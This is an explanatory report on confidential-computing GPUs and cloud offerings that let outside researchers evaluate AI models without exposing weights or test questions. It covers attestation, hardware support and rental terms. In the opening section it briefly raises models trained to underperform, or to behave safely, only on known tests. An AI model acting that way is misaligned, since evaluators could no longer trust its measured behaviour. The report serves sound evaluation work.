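# Confidential-Computing GPUs for Outside AI Researchers: Availability, Price and Access

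## What confidential GPUs do and why outside researchers need them

Confidential computing runs software on a machine whose operator cannot read what the software is processing. The processor encrypts its memory and signs a record of the programs it has loaded, so a customer can rent someone else's computer without trusting the staff who run it. The technique began on ordinary processors, and NVIDIA extended it to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, with its Hopper generation. The GPU setting that turns it on is called confidential mode. NVIDIA sells the feature mainly to firms with medical, financial or otherwise regulated data. A much smaller group of researchers, institutes and auditors also wants it for testing the AI models of companies they don't work for.

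### Two sets of secrets

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers guard their models' weights because they are a large investment and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. Most outside evaluators therefore send questions to the model and receive answers through an interface on the developer's servers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this access depends on the developer's discretion.

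The interface protects the developer but not the evaluator, whose test questions all reach the developer in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log the questions help, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, argue that questions can still end up in later training data by accident. They cite a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the case of a developer who deliberately trains a model to underperform, or to behave safely, only on the known tests.

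So either the evaluator must risk sharing its questions or the developer must risk sharing its weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe this choice from the developer's side, at Google DeepMind, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. In practice, the evaluator shares its questions. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) also describes existing methods as especially poor at protecting evaluators' secrets.

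### How an enclave works

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator and from other software. It shares the processor and memory with the rest of the machine, as ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out, although elsewhere in computing the word can mean a physically separate component. Cloud providers usually rent out enclaves as confidential virtual machines, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology protects from the provider. Ordinary software runs in them with little or no rewriting.

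CPUs alone are too slow for evaluating AI models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on a small Llama model in a CPU-only enclave and got 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. Confidential mode closes most of that gap by bringing the GPU inside the protected area. An evaluation on such a machine has six steps.

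1. **The machine starts.** The manufacturer has burned secret numbers into each processor, from which the chip derives a signing key, and it publishes certificates that vouch for that key. At every start the processor creates a fresh key and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with it. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, then agrees a session key with its driver so that traffic between processor and GPU is encrypted too.
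2. **The hardware measures the software.** Each layer, from firmware up to the application, computes a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. **Both parties check the attestation.** The attestation is a signed report containing these fingerprints. Each party supplies a random number that the report must include, which rules out an old report, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. It can do this properly only if the software is public and anyone can rebuild it into an identical file.
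4. **The parties release their keys.** The weights and the tests arrive encrypted. In the design in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a separate key service hands over the decryption key only after the attestation has passed.
5. **The job runs.** Inside the enclave the software works on unencrypted data, and isolation keeps everyone else out.
6. **Only agreed outputs leave.** In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues that means one aggregate result, with an attestation that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the keys.

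Both parties must still trust Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA, because nobody outside the chip makers can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware. Trask and colleagues say the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. This slightly overstates the protection, since a flaw in the chip or in the approved software would also be enough. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the product is meant to withstand. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips would hold up against a well-resourced state.

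Attestation can prove which file of weights the enclave loaded, but it cannot by itself prove that the developer's public service uses the same file. To make that possible, the developer would also have to run its commercial service in enclaves, so that someone could compare the two files' fingerprints.

### One customer or two

The white paper says confidential mode is meant to stop the host from reading or altering the code and data in the virtual machine. This protects one customer from the host, but an evaluation puts two parties, the developer and the evaluator, in the same virtual machine, and the hardware does not protect them from each other. If the developer controls the software inside, it can copy the evaluator's questions, and the attestation will still be genuine.

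The solution is software that both parties have read and approved. Trask and colleagues explain it with an old cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their balances. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Each millionaire uses the attestation to check that the enclave is running exactly this program before entering a balance.

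A model evaluation is harder because the code is secret as well. The developer does not want to show how it runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to show how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only approved public library functions, none of which can send data out of the machine. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, handles submission and approval, and the code runs only after both sides have agreed. The only extra power the party renting the machine has is to switch it off. Schnabl and colleagues instead lock the test code and the model in a sandbox, a sealed compartment within the enclave, and let out only the final score.

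Neither method is routine yet. A 2026 pilot on Google's Gemini was the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model. Rewriting the model's code to fit the approved list was too much work, and the evaluator accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

### Where the machine stands

Where the GPUs are housed changes who must trust whom. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design for an evaluation facility, treats the choice of location as a way to get more developers to take part, and offers three layouts that distribute trust differently. The options considered here are the developer's own data centre, a public cloud, and a machine run by a public body or other third party.

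If the GPUs are in the developer's data centre, the weights stay there, and the developer has to trust only that the approved software will not let the evaluator extract them through the results. The evaluator is worse off, because the developer from which it is hiding its tests owns the machine and has unlimited physical access to it, and chip makers promise the least protection against physical attacks. This may not matter to an evaluator with no secret tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for assessors who work inside the developer's live systems, and notes that most third-party evaluations so far have had no such access.

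When the machine is in a public cloud, the company that runs it is ideally neither the developer nor the evaluator. Both must then trust the cloud provider and the chip makers not to conspire against them, and the developer must also accept that its encrypted weights will be kept in a building it does not control. This arrangement is somewhat less valuable when the developer owns the cloud. The Gemini pilot ran on Google Cloud, and Trask and colleagues concede that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google more.

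The third location has a partial precedent. In TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran outsiders' detection software on its own machines against data it kept secret. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that each submission ran in its own virtual machine with one V100 GPU and no outgoing connections. The V100 is older than confidential mode, so the outsiders had to trust NIST with their code. A modern version could shield both parties from the host's staff. But a developer might still hesitate to send its weights to a government, because the hardware is weakest against government attackers. Scher and Thiergart, who have rival states in mind, say that work on data centres that all sides trust has to start early.

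### What the outside work requires

Most authors sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree on the boundaries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning in a fourth category, "outside-the-box". In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), white-box access includes the weights themselves, which an enclave withholds. Sorting access by what the machine has to do is simpler.

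**Questions and answers.** The evaluator sends prompts and scores the replies. This can expose dangerous capabilities and ways around a model's refusals, but the results depend on the evaluator's skill at prompting, and Charnock and colleagues call the method unreliable for finding backdoors. Evaluators can already do this work through the developer's ordinary interface. A confidential GPU also keeps the tests secret and proves what ran, which mostly benefits the evaluator.

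**Reading internal activations.** Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. Researchers examine them for things the answer may not reveal, such as an internal pattern associated with lying or an ability the model does not display. The developer also needs the enclave's protection here, because according to Charnock and colleagues a determined outsider could use activations and related signals to work out parts of the model, conceivably even its weights. Encryption does not prevent this if the evaluator may export everything it reads, so both parties must also agree to limit what leaves the enclave.

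Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has used an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute to copy activations out of GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, report that confidential mode made runs about 33% slower with the tool attached and 7% slower without it. To copy activations, the tool makes the processor send the GPU its instructions one at a time instead of replaying a recorded batch, and confidential mode delays each exchange between the two. The tool itself slowed runs more than the encryption did. In the published timings, a run of 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with confidential mode as well. These are a vendor's figures, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better-adapted tool to recover some of the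 lost speed.

**Fine-tuning.** The evaluator trains the model further on its own data, for instance to see what the model could do for someone who had trained away its refusals. Charnock and colleagues consider this a more reliable guide to the upper limit of a model's abilities than questioning alone. It also places the greatest demands on the hardware, because training needs GPU memory for gradients and other working values as well as the weights, and it produces a second set of weights that must also stay inside the protected environment. Pour Demain's proposed test harness covers reading and steering activations and some gradient analysis, but does not list fine-tuning.

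### What has to be in place

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what has been built. Hardware is only part of the reason, as Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck has shifted from computing overhead to legal agreements and code review. However, they worked with a model small enough to run on a single H100 GPU. For models with more than a trillion parameters, they expect to need clusters of confidential machines, which they name as the next step.

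At that size, an outside evaluator with a willing developer still needs hardware that supports confidential mode across enough GPUs to hold the model, a provider that rents out that hardware, and someone to pay for it.

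## Which GPUs support confidential mode, and in what group sizes

According to NVIDIA, its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of data-centre GPUs support confidential mode. The mode also depends on the CPU, several layers of software and how the operator has set up the machine, so an operator can own thousands of these GPUs and have no confidential capacity to rent. The number of GPUs that can work together under protection also differs between generations, and for a large model this matters more than how many GPUs the operator has.

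### What the machine needs besides the GPU

In the release notes for its version 580 driver, NVIDIA (2025) sets minimum versions for nearly every component. A working system needs all of the following:

- An Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. For AMD, Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend the newer SEV-SNP, which also guards against tampering with memory.
- Recent GPU firmware. H100s and H200s, for instance, need version 1.8.0 of the Hopper firmware.
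- A host operating system and a hypervisor (the program that creates virtual machines) that can handle TDX or SEV-SNP. In August 2025 this meant Linux kernel 6.11 or later on AMD machines, and a special branch of kernel 6.12 on Intel ones.
- A matching driver and operating system inside the virtual machine. Confidential mode does not support the usual compatibility features of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so researchers cannot freely combine older and newer versions.
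- A means of checking the attestation. NVIDIA runs an online service that compares the signed evidence from the GPU and the processor with a list of known good values. Customers can also check the GPU with a verifier program on their own machine.

The operator must turn on confidential mode before starting any virtual machine, then assign whole physical GPUs to each customer. A provider that normally rents bare machines must add virtualisation first. It also loses some maintenance tools, because the GPU limits the remote-management channel to anonymous health readings and disables the port engineers use for low-level debugging.

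Full confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, which programmers use to find out why code is slow, because they could leak information about a running job, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. A development mode keeps the encryption and restores the counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. A developer that insists on attestation would therefore not send its weights to that GPU, and the evaluator would have to tune its code on a stand-in model.

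In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until someone sets a "ready" flag on the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation software can set the flag, but the user can also set it by hand, so a careless customer can skip attestation and still get a machine that runs normally.

### The state of support in autumn 2026

The memory figures below are the manufacturers' nominal ones, rounded, and the group totals are simple multiplication.

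| Hardware | Largest protected group | Memory per chip | Memory of the group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 in full confidential mode, 8 in Protected PCIe | 80 GB | 640 GB | Supported: one GPU since April 2024, eight since April 2025 |
| H200 | 1 in full confidential mode, 8 in Protected PCIe | 141 GB | 1.1 TB | Supported |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 | 96 GB | 96 GB | Supported since August 2025 |
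| HGX B200 | 8, with encrypted NVLink | 180 GB | 1.4 TB | Supported: one GPU by August 2025, eight by July 2026 |
| HGX B300 | 8, with encrypted NVLink | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | Supported by July 2026 |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | The rack (72), on bare metal | 186 GB and 288 GB | 13 TB and 21 TB | NVIDIA announced support in October 2026; Google plans to offer it on GB300 |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | CoreWeave expects the machines in late 2026 |
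| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 21 TB | Racks have shipped; clouds still describe the confidential service as a plan |
| Google TPU 8tx | Unpublished | 216 GB | Unpublished | Announced in November 2026 |
| AMD GPUs | None confirmed | Varies | None confirmed | Unclear |

### Hopper: one GPU or all eight

NVIDIA opened confidential mode on the H100 to selected customers in July 2023. Its blog index, *Confidential Compute*, dates general access to 25 April 2024. At that point, a confidential virtual machine could hold one GPU. This single-GPU setup offers Hopper's strongest protection and suits models that fit in the GPU's memory, which is 80 GB on an H100 or 141 GB on an H200.

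Support for larger models came a year later, when Protected PCIe became generally available on 23 April 2025. PCIe is short for PCI Express, the standard connection between processor and GPU. In this mode, one confidential virtual machine receives all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches that join them. Traffic between the processor and the GPUs stays encrypted, but traffic between the GPUs, which travels over NVLink and through the switches, is unencrypted. NVIDIA removed that encryption to improve performance.

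When a model is too large for one GPU, each of the eight GPUs holds part of it, and they constantly exchange intermediate results. Protected PCIe sends these results between GPUs unencrypted. The same applies to gradients during fine-tuning and, with some ways of splitting a model, to pieces of the weights. Other customers cannot see this data, because they do not share the GPUs or the switches, and the attestation covers both. However, someone with physical access to the server could read the data by tapping the links between GPUs. NVIDIA says confidential mode should withstand simple taps on the PCI Express and memory connections, but Protected PCIe does not give the links between GPUs the same protection. Whether this risk matters to the developer or the evaluator depends on whose data centre the server is in.

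A second weakness of Protected PCIe is that the customer cannot change the encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with physical access or full administrative control could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it. Each message also uses one of a limited supply of numbers that make its encryption unique, and the application crashes if they run out. The remedy in both cases is to shut down the virtual machine and start a new one. This is a small nuisance when running a set of test questions, but a fine-tuning job lasting many days would have to save its progress and resume from there.

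Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled Hopper servers built around HGX, NVIDIA's standard board with eight GPUs and four switches, and it cannot protect groups of two or four GPUs. Since August 2025, NVIDIA has also supported dividing a Hopper server into several confidential virtual machines with one GPU each, but these GPUs cannot exchange data directly. Hopper can therefore protect one GPU fully or eight GPUs incompletely, but no group size in between. Pour Demain's experiment with GLM-5.1 on eight H200s presumably used Protected PCIe, since NVIDIA documents no other way to protect eight Hopper GPUs as a group.

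### Blackwell: when encrypted NVLink arrived

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, so protecting the links no longer slows them down much. The GPUs went on sale well before customers could use this encryption.

NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 conflict on how many GPUs one virtual machine can hold. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes a design that allows up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink. But according to the release notes, the software at that time supported the B200 only as a single GPU. The notes call the limit of one GPU per virtual machine "temporary".

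In a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The reply was that encryption for the B200 would come in "an upcoming release". Later in the discussion, a user reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption on version 590 of the driver. The posts are undated, but version 590 came after the version 580 driver of August 2025.

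By 2 July 2026, NVIDIA itself had confirmed that the HGX B200 and HGX B300 support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. It also published a test of Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with a version 595 driver. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 397 GB. One B300 has 288 GB, so the test must have used several GPUs. Encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs went from promised to supported between August 2025 and July 2026, so anyone reading a guide or seller's page from that period should check which driver it assumes.

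Faster encryption between the processor and a Blackwell GPU may not be available yet. Currently, software encrypts data in the processor's memory and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, where the GPU fetches it. Blackwell can also encrypt the connection directly, which is faster, but only if the processor and any PCI Express switch between it and the GPU support the same standard. Nertney and Mandakolathur list direct encryption as an option in one place and as a future feature in another, and the August 2025 release notes cover only bounce buffers. In a July 2026 post, NVIDIA still lists limited bandwidth between processor and GPU as one of two sources of lost speed.

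The RTX PRO 6000 is a smaller Blackwell card for servers, and NVIDIA supports it in confidential mode as a single GPU. Its memory chips sit outside the GPU package, so the card also encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory. The white paper describes confidential modes only for whole GPUs, although NVIDIA promotes the card's ability to split into several smaller virtual GPUs. With 96 GB of memory, the card is useful for small models and for developing an evaluation before moving it to larger machines.

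### Sharing a Blackwell server

To rent one or two Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode without paying for eight, an evaluator needs a provider that can divide a server among several confidential customers. NVIDIA's guidance on this is inconsistent. One version of its guide to confidential containers (packaged applications that each run in their own protected environment) requires the operator to assign all the GPUs on a host to a single virtual machine. But some sellers offer confidential Blackwell machines with anywhere from one to eight GPUs.

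NVIDIA's documents support the sellers' claims about single GPUs. The August 2025 release notes list the B200 with one GPU per virtual machine as a finished feature, not a trial. Only the Hopper entry explicitly allows several such virtual machines on one server, though a Blackwell server can probably run them too.

There is less evidence that confidential mode supports groups of two to seven GPUs. The white paper and the July 2026 post both use the words "up to" eight, which implies that a virtual machine may hold fewer. Neither describes two protected groups running at the same time on one server. A provider that sells a confidential virtual machine with four GPUs might therefore have to leave the server's other four idle, and would probably charge the customer for them.

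The rule in the container guide is probably a limit of the container software, since the same GPUs can be used individually in ordinary confidential virtual machines. An evaluator can reasonably expect to rent either one Blackwell GPU or all eight. For any number in between, the provider should be able to show an attestation from a machine divided into groups of that size. These limits don't affect work on the largest models, which need the whole server.

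### Racks of 72 GPUs

NVIDIA also sells complete racks, called NVL72, in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs so that they can work on one model. Together they have many terabytes of memory, far more than an eight-GPU server. If the whole rack is protected, a very large model fits inside a single protected group.

The current racks, GB200 and GB300, combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processor. Grace has neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP, so these racks did not meet the requirements in the August 2025 white paper. NVIDIA extended support to "Grace Blackwell NVL72" on 21 October 2026, according to the Sina news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). That name covers both racks, but the only cloud product in the report is Google's A4X Max, which uses the GB300. Google said the same day that it planned to bring rack-scale confidential computing to its bare-metal machines, according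 to RTTNews' *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026). It is therefore too early to count the many Grace Blackwell racks already in data centres as confidential capacity.

Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor, was designed for this use. It pairs 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera processors, and NVIDIA describes the GPUs, the processors and the links between them as a single security domain. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform to protect all three. If so, Grace Blackwell racks give less protection to at least one of them, probably the Grace processor. An evaluator offered a GB300 rack would want to know whether the attestation covers the processor's memory, because test questions pass through that memory before reaching the GPUs.

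The Rubin hardware has arrived sooner than the confidential service. NVIDIA presented the platform in January 2026 and has since announced full production. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that the racks were available at CoreWeave, a large neocloud, by 1 October. Google expected to open its Vera Rubin machines, called A5X, to all customers in November and hopes eventually to install up to 960,000 of the GPUs.

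Neither company had announced that customers could run a Vera Rubin rack in confidential mode. CoreWeave wrote in October that it intends to extend confidential computing to its processors, GPUs and NVLink connections, starting with selected bare-metal machines. The only system it named was the HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU server due in the last quarter of 2026. Unlike the racks, this server uses Intel or AMD processors, so it is more like the machines on which confidential mode already works.

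### Confidential bare metal

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA also launched Confidential Bare Metal for developers of frontier models who want to run them on other companies' hardware. The customer gets a whole dedicated server without a virtual machine and manages all the software on it. Hardware isolation, attestation and access controls prevent the data-centre company from accessing the model. NVIDIA also offers confidential virtual machines and containers. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, plans to build Confidential Bare Metal into Model Vault, its service for running models on customers' behalf.

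The product could help outside evaluators by putting confidential hardware in many more data centres, but its only customer is the model's owner. NVIDIA says that AI labs and model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves". The product protects the owner against the data-centre company, and the evaluator has no defined role. A researcher cannot rent such a server and expect a model to be on it. For an evaluation, the developer has to set aside time on a machine it could be using to serve paying customers, install software that both sides have approved, and pass on the attestation.

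The evaluator's own secrets are also harder to protect on bare metal. The developer controls the operating system and everything above it, so the attestation would have to cover all that software, and someone would have to read more code than on a confidential virtual machine, where only the software inside the machine needs inspection. NVIDIA has published a design for confidential virtual machines that fits an evaluation better, although NVIDIA wrote it for businesses. The developer keeps sole control of the weights and source code, while the other party decides which inputs enter and where the outputs go.

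Confidential bare metal could still help evaluators check that the model they are testing is the one the public uses. A developer that ran its commercial service on it would already be producing the attestations needed for that check.

### AMD GPUs and Google TPUs

NVIDIA makes all the GPUs with documented support for confidential mode. AMD supplies many of the processors that make this mode possible, but it is unclear whether its own GPUs have an equivalent. The confidential-computing part of AMD's November 2026 statement, carried in IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), is about AMD processors attached to Google's chips.

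Those chips are Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs for AI and uses for its Gemini models. The new system, TPU 8tx, combines an existing TPU with AMD processors, and both companies call it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. AMD's SEV technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says the intended uses include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and ordinary question answering, so in principle the system would support the most demanding kinds of outside research.

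Too little public information is available about confidential computing on Google's TPUs to plan around it yet. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remain unpublished and Google's documentation still rules out attaching TPUs to its confidential virtual machines. Neither article gives the number of TPUs that can share one protected environment. If Google fills these gaps, an evaluator could test a Gemini model on the type of chip it normally runs on, without Google first having to adapt the model to NVIDIA hardware.

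### Beyond a single server

In clusters that train and serve large models, the network card usually reads data directly from GPU memory and sends it over a fast network to a GPU in another server, without involving the CPU. NVIDIA calls this technique GPUDirect RDMA, and the August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing, in both the single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe. The notes list several other missing features as possible additions in a future release, but not GPUDirect RDMA.

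The incompatibility arises because a confidential virtual machine blocks untrusted devices from its memory, and an ordinary network card is not part of the chain of attestation. Two confidential servers can still communicate if software on one encrypts the data, passes it through the processor and sends it to the other, which decrypts it. Each server then needs its own attestation. If a model were split between servers, the GPUs would have to wait for this slower route repeatedly while producing each answer. Fine-tuning would be slowed even more, because the GPUs would also have to exchange gradients.

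Customers who rely on a cloud provider's own network encryption would still have to trust the provider, because the provider runs it. CoreWeave, for example, encrypts the traffic on its backbone, which protects customers only against outsiders who tap the cables.

These release notes are more than a year old, so NVIDIA may have lifted the restriction, but none of its later announcements describes a protected group that spans several servers. Outside evaluators are therefore limited in practice to eight GPUs until NVIDIA announces such a group or a cloud provider rents out a 72-GPU rack in confidential mode. Eight B300s have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, which must hold the model, its working data and the evaluator's tools.

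## Which clouds rent confidential GPUs, where and on what terms

In late 2026, Microsoft and Google both rent out confidential GPUs, but only one per machine. Amazon has its own attestation system, which covers GPU machines but requires the customer to trust Amazon. Anyone who needs eight GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential mode has to look to neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs. An evaluator therefore has plenty of choice for a small model but very little for a frontier-scale one (about a trillion parameters or more).

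Clouds rent out machines in several ways. An on-demand machine starts at once, at list price, and runs until the customer stops it. A spot machine is cheaper, but the provider can take it back at any moment. With Google's flex-start, a request waits in a queue until a machine is free. A reservation sets capacity aside for one customer. The large clouds also set a quota on how much each account can rent, and a customer may have to apply to raise it.

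The table covers only machines that use NVIDIA's confidential mode. Products and limits change often, so the last column dates the information.

| Provider and GPU | Most GPUs offered | Where | Ways to rent | Approval or minimum term | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, H100 | 1 | Four regions, at least three of them in the US | Pay-as-you-go | Quota | March to November 2026 |
| Google A3, H100 | 1 | Three zones: Netherlands, Iowa, Ohio | Spot, flex-start | Two quotas; flex-start lasts 10 minutes to 7 days | June to August 2026 |
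| Google G4, RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | 36 zones in 19 regions | On-demand, spot, flex-start, reservation | Quota | June to August 2026 |
| Verda, B200 or B300 | 8 | European Union | On-demand, spot | None listed | 24 November 2026 |
| Verda, RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | European Union | On-demand, spot | None listed | 24 November 2026 |
| Phala, H100 | 2 | Western US | On-demand, reserved | 24 hours | 29 November 2026 |
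| Phala, H200 | 8 | Western US, India | On-demand, reserved | 24 hours | 29 November 2026 |
| Phala, B300 | 8 | Eastern and western US | Monthly, reserved | 30 days | 29 November 2026 |
| Corvex, B200 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | 3 March 2026 |

### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft Azure made a confidential GPU generally available almost a year before Google did. Hande (2024), in *General Availability*, announced it on 24 September 2024 and recommended it for small and medium-sized models, such as the speech-recognition model Whisper and the language model Llama 2. The machine, NCC H100 v5, has one H100 with 94 GB of memory instead of the usual 80 GB. It also has 40 processor cores and 320 GiB of ordinary memory, which AMD's SEV-SNP protects.

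The product has hardly changed since. In March 2026, Microsoft's *GPU options* listed no other family of confidential GPU machines, and so no H200 or Blackwell successor. In June, Microsoft's *NCCadsH100v5 series* still showed a single size with one GPU. Microsoft does offer Blackwell GPUs in its non-confidential NCv6 series, which it has been adding to more regions during 2026.

Microsoft launched the machine in two regions, East US 2 and West Europe, and now offers it in four. On 7 November 2026, *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, a page on the cloud price tracker CloudPrice, listed East US 2, Central US, South Central US and a fourth region whose name only subscribers can see. The fourth is probably West Europe, since the machine launched there. An evaluator that must keep its data in Europe would need to confirm this with Microsoft first.

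CloudPrice also estimates that a model with 33 billion parameters needs about 79 GB at full precision (two bytes per parameter), including working memory, which nearly fills the GPU. A larger model could fit at lower precision, but not one near frontier scale. Renting several of these machines doesn't help much, because CloudPrice lists them without RDMA, which provides fast networking between servers.

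Azure measures quota in processor cores, and each machine uses 40. A free account's quota is too small for even one machine. Paying customers can request more through a support ticket, but Microsoft warns that quotas are "credit limits, not capacity guarantees", so an evaluator can have its quota approved and still find no machine available. Customers can't resize the machine later, and they have to arrange their own backup in case of an outage.

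### Google Cloud

Google sells two confidential GPU machines. The A3 has stronger protection for the processor's memory, and the G4 is much easier to rent.

The A3 combines one H100 with Intel's TDX. It entered preview on 25 April 2025 and became generally available on 31 July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* listed it in three zones (separate parts of a cloud region), in the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* still listed the same three in August 2026.

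Google Cloud rents confidential A3 machines only as spot or flex-start instances, not on demand, according to its *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. Both are awkward for an evaluation. When Google takes back a spot machine, the enclave shuts down and its keys are lost, so the developer and the evaluator have to check a new attestation and reload the weights and tests. A flex-start machine runs for a period the customer sets in advance, from 10 minutes to 7 days, and is deleted at the end if the customer follows Google's instructions. A week is enough for most sets of test questions, but a longer fine-tuning job would have to save its progress in encrypted form and queue again.

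According to Google Cloud's *GPU quota*, the A3 also needs two quotas, one for interruptible H100s in the chosen region and one for all the customer's GPUs worldwide. Google can refuse either request. If it approves, the new limit should appear about 15 minutes after the confirmation email.

At least one Google customer with the right quota and machine type has still reported being blocked. *Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, describes an error message about a missing "experiment flag" on the user's project. The user guessed that Google was admitting only selected projects to what was then a preview. If so, the restriction may have ended with the preview in July 2025. This single report doesn't show how Google treats customers now.

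The G4 has one RTX PRO 6000. Its confidential version entered preview on 16 June 2026 and became generally available on 7 August. At the preview, Lugani and Narjala (2026) said in *Verifiable, private AI* that Google was offering it in every region with the ordinary G4. In August that meant 36 zones in 19 regions across Asia, Europe and the United States. Customers can rent it on demand or reserve it, and this makes it the more practical of Google's two machines for most small projects.

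The G4's processor uses AMD's older SEV technology, which lacks the tamper protection of SEV-SNP. A developer with a valuable model might therefore insist on the A3, which the evaluator would have to rent on spot or flex-start terms.

Intel's TDX firmware has had vulnerabilities too. Google disclosed some in February and August 2026 and said it was addressing them. An attestation identifies the firmware, so the two parties can agree beforehand on the oldest version they will accept.

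Google also offers Confidential Space, a ready-made environment in which several organisations can process data together without showing it to each other or to Google. This is close to what an outside evaluation needs, because whoever operates the job can't see the data either. Lugani and Narjala announced in June 2026 that H100 support was generally available and that Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can now verify the environment in place of Google's own service. Using an outside verifier would reduce the dependence on Google that weakened the Gemini pilot, although Google would still run the machines.

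None of these products links multiple GPUs. Google Cloud does not allow clusters of confidential GPU machines, and it lists none with more than one GPU.

### Amazon's own attestation

Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies on its own hardware and software, the Nitro System, to keep its staff away from customers' data. In June 2026, AWS credited this protection to Nitro and did not mention NVIDIA's confidential mode. Nitro consists of a security chip, a small hypervisor, and custom cards that handle storage and networking. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states that nobody can log in to the host or read a customer's memory, because Amazon built no mechanism to do so.

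Amazon's design kept its own staff out, but customers couldn't prove to anyone else what software they were running. Amazon addressed this on 23 September 2025 with EC2 instance attestation (AWS, 2025). Instances are the virtual machines Amazon rents out through its EC2 service. Attestation is available in all of Amazon's commercial regions and covers instances with GPUs.

In an evaluation, it would work like this:

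1. The two parties agree on a machine image, a file that holds the operating system and every program the instance will run. Amazon's tools compute a fingerprint of its contents.
2. The developer encrypts its weights, and the evaluator its tests, with keys in Amazon's key-management service. Each sets a rule that only an instance with the agreed fingerprint may use the key.
3. The instance starts from the image. NitroTPM, a security module that Nitro provides to the instance, produces a report with the fingerprints of what has actually loaded.
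4. The key service compares the report with the rule and allows decryption only if they match.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* makes the customer responsible for configuring the image, including locking out the customer's own administrators. If the evaluator rents the instance and leaves itself a way to log in, the developer's weights will be exposed even though the attestation report is genuine. A developer that prefers to keep its keys outside Amazon has more work to do, because AWS requires an outside service to build its own way of checking the reports.

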